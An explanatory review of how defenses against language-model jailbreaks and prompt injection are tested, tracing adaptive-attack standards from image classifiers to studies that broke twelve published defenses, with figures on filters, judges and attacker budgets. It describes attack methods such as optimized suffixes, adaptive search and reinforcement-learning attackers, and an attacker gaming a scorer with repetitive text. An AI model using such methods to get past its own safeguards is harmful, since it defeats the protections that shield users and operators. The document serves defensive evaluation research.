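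IEEE S&P publishes a meta-review of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, a policy that apparently began with the 2024 conference, which accepted Sabre. The meta-review lists the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns, and the paper's authors can add a reply with the same word limit. A reader could then see whether the committee had doubts about an attack, but the meta-review is written before publication, so it won't mention problems that critics find later.

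#### Would a written rule have helped?

A rule that only required an adaptive attack would probably not have stopped Sabre. Its designers had attacked their own defense with BPDA, and a reviewer could easily have accepted that as adaptive. A more useful rule would require designers to plot accuracy against the attacker's budget until accuracy falls to random guessing, and to explain any curve that doesn't fall that far. Reviewers could check the plot without running code or knowing how the defense works, and it would have exposed the flaws in both S&P papers.

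## Did the norm carry over to defenses against language-model jailbreaks?

The norm carried over only in part. Researchers who attack language-model defenses adopted the 2020 standard almost unchanged, and some designers now test their own defenses with adaptive attacks. But *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defenses, reports that designers still test most such defenses on fixed, hand-written attack strings. The fullest evidence that such tests are misleading comes from October 2025, when researchers bypassed twelve defenses, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero.

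### The first defenses, in 2023

Someone testing an image classifier can start with PGD, which changes many pixels slightly. Text doesn't allow slight changes, because an attacker can only swap one token (a word or part of a word) for another. In 2023 Andy Zou and others, including Carlini, published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an optimizer that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Designers of early jailbreak defenses relied heavily on GCG to test their work.

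In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the image literature applied to text. They saw little point in a perturbation budget, since nobody inspects a prompt to see whether an attacker has altered it. Instead, they limited the attacker's computation to the 513,000 model evaluations that GCG's designers had used. Athalye and colleagues had rejected such caps for image defenses. Jain and colleagues argued that attacks on language models already take five or six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, so a defense that increases the computation further has some value.

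One of their defenses rejects a prompt with high perplexity, which means that a language model finds its wording improbable. GCG's strings look like gibberish, and the filter caught all of them on four models and 99% on a fifth. Jain and colleagues then attacked the filter adaptively by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term falls as the model comes closer to complying with the request, the second falls as the text becomes more ordinary, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.1, the attack almost always got past a filter that scored the whole prompt at once. When the filter checked the prompt ten tokens at a time, only 20% of the attacks got through, and at higher values of α the attack no longer jailbroke the model. The researchers concluded that the filter worked even in the white-box setting, at least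 against the optimizers available at the time. The filter also rejected about one in ten harmless prompts.

Weighted sums like this one had misled testers before. Carlini and Wagner, for example, needed a different loss to get past the dropout detector. GCG's failure against the ten-token filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, though Jain and colleagues didn't claim much more than that.

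Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG's strings are fragile. Changing 10% of the characters in a string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defense makes N copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in every copy, and runs the model on all of them. If more than half of the answers are harmful, it returns one of the harmful answers, and otherwise one of the harmless ones. If a copy defeats the attack with probability α (a different α from the one above), the defense succeeds with probability

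$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the formula gives 99.4% for α = 0.8 and 15% for α = 0.3. The formula is correct, but to calculate α the designers assume that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. An attacker who knows about the defense would look for a prompt that survives such changes, which would make the assumption false. Randomized smoothing for images, which this defense is modeled on, needs no such assumption.

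Robey and colleagues listed resistance to adaptive attacks among the properties a defense should have. They tested SmoothLLM against four existing attacks and reported that it also resisted an adaptive version of GCG. *SmoothLLM* (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, still claims this, although its abstract now uses the phrase "improved robustness" where the preprint referred to the state of the art. An adaptive GCG is a fair test of a defense against GCG, but it does not cover attackers who would switch to another method after reading the paper.

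*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji et al., 2025) describes a related defense that transforms the copies in ways meant to keep their meaning. The paper reports strong robustness against hand-written jailbreaks and three existing automatic attacks.

### The 2020 definition reaches language models

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) explicitly applied the standard for image defenses to language-model jailbreaks. They took their definition of an adaptive attack from Tramèr and colleagues and modeled their recommendations on the 2019 and 2020 guidance. All three had worked on RobustBench. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2025 conference.

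They mostly attacked the safety training built into models, not separate defenses. For each model they chose a prompt template and, where the provider's interface allowed it, improved an added string by random search, with up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request. On 50 harmful requests it succeeded every time against models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (They used GPT-4 to judge success, and on one older Claude model about 20% of its verdicts were false positives.)

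The clearest case for adaptive attacks is R2D2, a model that HarmBench's developers adversarially trained against GCG. HarmBench is a 2024 collection of harmful requests and automated attacks.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG, which it was trained against | 6% |
| Best attack in HarmBench | 61% |
| General template with random search | 12% |
| Template chosen for R2D2 | 90% |
| The same template with random search | 100% |

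The first two figures come from HarmBench, which used other requests and another judge, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. The last three come from one set-up. The general template with random search reached 100% on one of Meta's models but only 12% on R2D2, while the template chosen for R2D2 did worse on other models. A tester who used either one as a standard attack would have badly overestimated some model's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that even a large suite of static attacks, such as HarmBench, can greatly overestimate robustness.

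Other researchers were breaking separate defenses by then. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, summarizes a 2025 study by Qiusi Zhan and others, who tested eight published injection defenses with adaptive attacks and got past each one more than half the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, was broken in a way that closely followed the pattern of 2020. Its designers had chosen a strong kind of attack, which directly alters the model's numerical representation of the prompt, but had tested the defense against a weak version of it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Schwinn and Geisler made three modifications to that attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released models.

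### Twelve defenses in one study

The largest study so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026. Its fourteen authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tramèr. They chose twelve defenses of four types:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks untrusted data so that the model can tell it from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data. RPO adds an optimized string to the prompt.
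- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

They also used four kinds of attack (gradient descent, reinforcement learning, automated search and people), but tested no defense against all four. They used the gradient attack, unmodified GCG, only on RPO. They used reinforcement learning on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, giving the attacking model the methods section of each defense's paper and 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. The researchers tested the other eight defenses against both search and people. In the search attack, a language model rewrites an injection after seeing how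 the defended system responded, for up to 800 queries. The human attacks came from a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Those eight tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and similar tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, so Nasr and colleagues could compare a static attack with an adaptive one on the same defense. The table shows one defense of each type.

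| Type | Defense and underlying model | Static template | Search attack | Search attack without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 100% |
| Filtering | PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 100% |

The critics measured the static figures themselves. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on all of HarmBench against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that their detector caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as well as an undefended one.

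PIGuard did best of the detectors, holding the attack success rate to 71%. But with PIGuard in place, Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's robustness would last if someone tuned it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

#### Feedback or knowledge?

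The attacks in the study differ in how closely they fit the older definition of an adaptive attack, which is one that somebody designs for a specific defense. The search attack is a general program that adjusts to each defense, much like AutoAttack, which counts as static. But the search attack's language model can change its whole approach after reading a defense's responses, while AutoAttack can only change its step size.

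The results for MELON help separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defense's design, though one defense on one model is weak evidence for a general rule. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static template succeeded 23% of the time. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time with feedback alone, and 95% when the researchers also gave it full knowledge of MELON's design. Most of the gain came from feedback, but knowing the design eliminated most of the attack's remaining failures.

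### Limits of the twelve results

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable across the twelve defenses, because the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success varied. Success meant a harmful answer in one test, a particular phrase in another, and an unauthorized email in a third. The researchers also call their automated attacks less reliable than PGD is for images, so a low success rate in the study wouldn't establish that a defense works.

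The abstract's success rate of "above 90% for most" defenses also depends on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The researchers believe a larger query budget would have raised these figures but didn't test this. Some of these defenses may have helped on that model, at least against an attacker with 800 queries.

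The results on GPT-5 Mini are also the best argument against the static template. The template succeeded 0% of the time on that model, both with each of the defenses and with no defense. A new defense tested with this model and template would have received a perfect score even if it did nothing.

Participants in the contest beat every challenge, but a defense could still make their work harder. On one task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with only 0.4% when MELON was in place. On a different task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in its reasoning mode, the success rate was 12.8% without the Protect AI detector and 32.5% when Nasr and colleagues switched it on. A detector is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the higher rate probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted. The drop with MELON could have the same cause, but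 it is proportionally much larger.

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defenses, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted data. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. They add that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. One of the excluded defenses is CaMeL, which five of them had helped design. Their reason for the exclusion is sound, but without these defenses the study can't support the claim that every kind of injection defense fails.

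### Is practice "strictly worse" than a decade ago?

Nasr and colleagues describe current practice as "strictly worse" than it was ten years earlier, in early research on adversarial examples. They are right in one respect. The designers of defensive distillation used a single existing attack, but they ran it on the distilled network, so it computed new adversarial examples for that network. A designer who runs AgentDojo's template reuses the same text each time, which is closer to testing an image defense with a fixed set of old adversarial images.

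"Strictly" worse should mean worse in every respect, though, and that is hard to defend. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no image defenses faced an adaptive attack in 2017. Jain and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on language-model defenses in 2023, the SmoothLLM paper reported one, and the paper on Data Sentinel, one of the twelve, reported several. Some of these attempts were weak, but so were most of the attempts on image defenses in 2020. No one has published a comparable count for language-model defenses.

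Designers of jailbreak defenses in 2023 arguably had less excuse for weak testing than designers of image defenses did in 2015. They could read an evaluation checklist and accounts of thirty broken defenses, neither of which existed in 2015. But reviewers of image defenses could later ask for a score on AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (2026) points out that language models have no equivalent for jailbreak evaluation, and that one would be considerably harder to design, partly because it would have to work on any arrangement of models and filters. Nasr and colleagues now think that testing language-model defenses has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts write a new attack by hand for each target.

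### Replies, and defenses that held up

Published replies from the designers of the twelve defenses are hard to find. But two of the critics had a stake in defenses they broke. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote an online guide to the sandwich defense. Their involvement doesn't replace replies from the other designers, but it makes the results harder to dismiss as the work of hostile outsiders.

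Some developers were testing adaptively before the study appeared. Google DeepMind described such tests of its Gemini models in May 2025, and Nasr and colleagues list that report's attack among the precursors of their own search. Lakera, a security company, runs a game called Gandalf in which players try to get a password out of a defended model and change their approach when a defense stops them. Lakera says it has used the results to develop its defenses.

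The defenses that have held up best restrict the system around the model instead of relying on the model to recognize attacks. *AutoDojo* tested ten leading defenses adaptively and found that some still gave protection, especially system-level ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Of nine configurations, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The exception, a filter in ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test favored the filter because the testers had planted the secrets and knew exactly what to block, whereas harmful advice comes in too many forms for such a check.

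Progent, which limits the actions an agent can take, is another example. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary report without peer review, Progent's designers had already tested it adaptively. The report's own adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the static attack. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attack, so the adaptive rate should not be lower. Either the difference is noise, which is likely with only three runs, or the adaptive attack was weak. Under the 2019 checklist's rule of counting the best attack on each input, the success rate is at least 4.2%.

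### Defense papers in 2026

There seems to be no published count of how many defense papers accepted in 2026 include an adaptive attack, or of how often reviewers of jailbreak defenses ask for one, although ICLR's reviews are public. Three benchmark papers describe general practice. *AutoDojo* says that designers test most injection defenses on fixed strings. *PIArena* (2026) found that an attack that revises itself did significantly better than static ones against nearly all the defenses it tried, and urges designers to use such attacks during development. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, say that most safety benchmarks use attacks collected in advance. In their own tests, the success rate was 0–1% when they counted only the attacker's first attempt. All three papers introduce a new benchmark, so their authors have some reason to stress the gap, and none of these passages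 gives a percentage for "most".

*Revisiting JBShield* says that credible safety claims require adaptive evaluation. It breaks a jailbreak defense that monitors a model's internal activity. It then proposes a replacement and tests that against adaptive attacks too.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) proposes an injection defense and tests existing ones against both static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against the static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time.

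Nasr and colleagues had reached attack success rates of 96% against MetaSecAlign and between 71% and 95% against MELON. Both papers report adaptive tests, and different models and budgets probably explain much of the difference between their results. But a reader who saw only the later paper would think considerably better of both defenses.

An accepted paper can also still draw conclusions from static attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), in the *Findings* of the July 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, reports that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique it evaluated. It suggests that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks succeed in practice. This is a useful correction for attacks tested only on models without filters. But its abstract doesn't mention attacks adapted to the filters, and Nasr and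 colleagues got past four detectors by adapting their attacks. Counting an attack as detected when at least one filter catches it also favors the defender, who in reality has to choose filters before seeing the attack. Running all of them would catch more attacks but would also block more harmless requests.

These papers can't show what share of designers test adaptively, because a paper with "adaptive" in its title is much easier to find than one that left the test out. They also provide little evidence about reviewers. Conferences list two of them for 2026, *Adaptive Adversaries* and the study of safety filters, but both evaluate models and defenses rather than propose a new defense. The two papers that do propose one may not have been through review.

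## How strong an attacker should a language-model defense be tested against?

Nasr and colleagues recommend testing a language-model defense against an attacker who knows how it works, has plenty of computing power, and uses both people and programs to find attacks. Some security researchers object that few real attackers fit this description. Testing is also less standardized than for images, because no attack program is as reliable on language models as PGD is on image classifiers. Testers therefore have to make several choices that can make the same defense look strong or useless.

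### Why the image recipe doesn't transfer

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved from classifiers to language models.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image and the change to the image stays within a set limit. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of either condition, since "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker may enter any text. It is also unclear which successes should count. A user can get a model to output harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, but Rando and colleagues note that this reveals no meaningful weakness.

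Searching for attacks is harder too, because an attacker can't change a token slightly. The attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but must then replace the token with another real one, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of that replacement. The number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 strings of twenty tokens, far fewer than the 10^3780 allowed images around one CIFAR-10 picture.

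The attacker also has no exact objective to optimize. Automated attacks usually maximize a proxy, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to the request. Rando and colleagues call this kind of optimization extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say that the best attacks often come from people.

The system under test can also change. Companies update their models without announcing it and may add filters that outsiders can't see, so two groups that test the same product a few months apart may get different results for reasons neither can identify.

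Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in any context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think worst-case security has barely improved. They would like researchers who want to advance the science to work on narrow, formal problems, like those the perturbation budget made possible for images. Limiting the length of an added string would define one such problem, but the field has mostly avoided such limits.

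### How much computing power?

Nasr and colleagues would not cap the attacker's strength. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver, as with a good cipher. But they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

Nasr and colleagues' own search attack needed much less, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Such a plateau doesn't prove that the attack has found everything, because results varied widely between runs. They expect several independent runs to help more than one longer run.

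### What should the attacker know?

Nasr and colleagues ask companies to give human testers the details of every defense in the system, in keeping with Kerckhoffs' principle. Their results for MELON showed that knowing these details can matter.

Labels such as "black-box" don't describe an attacker's knowledge precisely enough. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 security papers and found that "black-box" could mean an attacker who knows nothing about the model or one who already has similar models trained for the same task. It recommends stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system. For a chatbot with a filter, a paper might state that the attacker has the model's weights, sees only whether the filter blocked a message, and knows nothing about the developer's instructions.

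### How many attempts?

*Adaptive Adversaries*, the 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, shows how much the choice of attacker matters. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks another model that has a task to do and a rule to follow, such as keeping a password secret. The attacker sees how its earlier attempts failed, while the defender starts fresh each time. The table gives the share of 315 trials per defender in which the attacker succeeded.

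| Defending model | First attempt only | Up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their ICML abstract, Jain, Hartmann and Li give slightly higher figures of 8.3–19.0% for the longer test. The success rate was still rising when they stopped at 15 attempts, so both sets of figures are probably too low for a more persistent attacker.

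The increase might have come simply from the attacker having more chances. To check this, they tested an attacker in three scenarios, giving it 15 attempts with or without access to its own history. It succeeded in 13 of 36 trials with the history and in none of 36 without it. The sample is small, but the result suggests the attacker benefited from learning about the defender.

In another test, attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the defender had no record of earlier attempts, but only 31% when it did. A tester should therefore state whether the attacker can open a new session to clear that record, as users of most chatbots can.

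*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, reports success rates at different budgets and recommends that others state the number of attempts for each rate. Readers can't compare defenses without that number, because a 5% success rate on the first attempt may indicate a weaker defense than 15% after fifteen attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons between unlike quantities.

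### People or programs?

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the participants in their contest on 29 scenarios, each combining a defense with a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants collectively in 100%.

This comparison favors the human participants, because a scenario counted as a human success if any of them broke it, and hundreds may have tried, whereas the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is therefore better evidence for using a crowd than for the claim that an individual expert outperforms the search. Still, a tester using only the search would have missed working attacks in nine scenarios.

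Language models used as attackers may also refuse to try some strategies, so Jain, Hartmann and Li see their benchmark as a complement to human testing. Few academics who design defenses can offer prize money, as the contest did. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking their defense by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily query.

### Who decides whether an attack worked?

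Testers can't read thousands of answers, so they usually have another language model judge whether each one is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that five attack methods drew from four models. For a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge scored 45% on one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on another's.

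The sample makes the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use. People labeled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. But a reported success rate depends on flagged answers, so errors among them matter most. The paper also reports that 78% of the flagged answers were really harmful, although its own counts give 22%.

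False alarms add up when an attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a grader has a 1% chance of mislabeling each harmless answer as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and 99.97% after 800. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then almost certainly be counted as jailbroken after 800 attempts.

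*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for answers the judge wrongly flags as harmful by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If the judge reports 90% success and its precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 27%. In one comparison, an attack that submits many randomly altered copies of a request went from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. The correction is rough, because a request may have several flagged answers and only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. Testers can get a more reliable result by collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped less, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

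A judge can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a defense whose output filter resembles the judge. The filter blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged, and the judge misses the harmful answers that get through, so the defense can score almost perfectly without being effective.

An automated attacker may also learn to exploit the scoring instead of breaking the defense. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, their attacker raised its score by using repetitive text. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

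### Fixed benchmarks and live attackers

HarmBench and AgentDojo give researchers common tasks, but they don't supply a shared adaptive attack.

| Benchmark | Attacker's goal | Attacks supplied | How it decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Help with causing harm | Harmful requests and automated attacks | A judge model |
| AgentDojo | An action the user didn't want | A fixed template | A program checks what the agent did |
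| *Adaptive Adversaries* | A leaked secret, a wrong decision or a forbidden action | None in advance; a model writes them during the test | A program checks the answer |

A programmed check avoids most of the problems with judge models, but AgentDojo's check sometimes failed during the contest, and people had to decide appeals.

Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, but testers learn less from them about a new system. Jain, Hartmann and Li saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed them against the original model and two others. The inputs succeeded in 67% of trials against the original model, but in only 12% against the other two. Part of the drop may come from a stricter definition of success in the replays. Even so, a model can do well on a saved set of attacks just because somebody collected them on a different model.

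The average success rate can also hide where a model is weak. In one scenario, attackers extracted a session secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 trials and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 60. In another, false claims of authority misled Gemini in 26 of 60 trials and Opus in none. When the researchers added a paragraph telling the models to trust earlier instructions over later ones, the attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%, but the session secret leaked as often as before.

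*Adaptive Adversaries* is a limited standard because its main test gives the models no tools, and most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario have only five trials. A defense's designer could use it as a minimum test, much as Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack to be used for images.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. In July 2022, a commercial detector sent 9,174 pages to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these and found 100 possible adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, and the researchers doubted that any of the phishers had computed a gradient.

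They acknowledge they can't be certain. The sample also leaves out any attack that worked so well that the detector confidently passed the page, so a strong gradient attack might never have reached the analysts.

An attacker also has to get past checks outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks for automated activity, fake accounts and suspicious behavior before it classifies the content of a post. Someone who sends thousands of test messages may lose the account before succeeding, and usually can't tell which check was responsible.

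Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, conclude that researchers have been too lenient with attacks and too strict with defenses. Attackers usually have to probe a system before they can exploit it, and defenders could detect the probing, but detection earns no credit in a test that allows unlimited queries. They cite as implausible an attack from a 2023 USENIX paper, in which a hospital employee has full access to the model that monitors who reads patient records. They argue that the employee would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the monitoring entirely. They also say reviewers often reject defenses merely because they suspect the evaluation was weak, though the Sabre case shows that reviewers are not always so strict.

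These objections are weaker for language models. Real attackers use simple tactics much like those of the contest participants, who wrote some text, saw what happened and tried again. A tester who wants realism should therefore use more human attackers, not weaker programs.

A defense deserves credit for limiting queries if the system enforces the limits, but the tester has to check whether an attacker can avoid them, for example by practicing on another model. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, although few attacks transferred from Gemini to GPT-5.4.

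### What is a filter worth?

Nasr and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo show how well four filters stop an unskilled attacker, represented by the static template.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static template succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
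| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Only PIGuard stopped the template completely, but it also sharply reduced performance on ordinary tasks. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the template's success. A company can't assume that a filter too weak to stop skilled attackers will still stop unskilled ones.

The last column is one way to measure the effort an attack takes. PIGuard raised the median from 13 queries to 46, and this understates its effect because the median leaves out scenarios where the search failed. Even so, running 46 automated queries takes an attacker little effort.

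Query counts can also be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which four teams disguised ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winning team of two made 320 queries over 42 days, while a person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but probably not the least human effort. Elapsed time isn't a perfect measure of effort either, because the winners spent some of it waiting to see what their rivals did. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend counting time and expertise as well as queries.

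### Does a cheap break void the claim?

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. One inexpensive attack is enough to refute a designer's claim that a defense prevents prompt injection, even if most criminals would not have found that attack. Attackers can also share what they find. In the replay experiment, saved attacks worked again on the same model about two thirds of the time, so an unskilled attacker could copy a method that took an expert weeks to develop.

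A designer could make the weaker claim that a defense increases the resources an attacker needs. That claim is reasonable, but it needs an adaptive test too. The most efficient attack a tester finds gives only an upper bound on the resources needed, just as the strongest attack tried gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A designer who tries only poor attacks will overestimate both.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues say explicitly that researchers may evaluate attackers with perfect knowledge, and that companies with limited budgets may reasonably deal with common threats first. A company choosing a filter needs to know how much everyday abuse it stops, but that figure doesn't support a paper's claim that the filter is secure.

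### Restricting the system by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, is one of the plan-then-execute defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out of their study. If a user asks an agent with such a defense to summarize three emails, the plan is to read them and write a summary. Instructions hidden in an email can't add a step that sends a password to a stranger, however many times the attacker tries.

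Like a robustness certificate for an ℓ2 ball, this guarantee covers only one kind of attack. The agent also can't fully plan some tasks in advance. If a user asks it to do whatever a manager's email says, it must either refuse the task or read the email and let untrusted text influence its actions.

A fixed plan also doesn't ensure that the data is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent can follow its plan exactly and still pay the attacker, unless some other rule restricts where the money may go. A fixed plan doesn't stop a jailbreak either, because the attacker is the user who makes the request.

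Given these limits, Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the agent's actions depend at least partly on the data it reads. On other tasks, an attack success rate of zero would only confirm what the design already guarantees.
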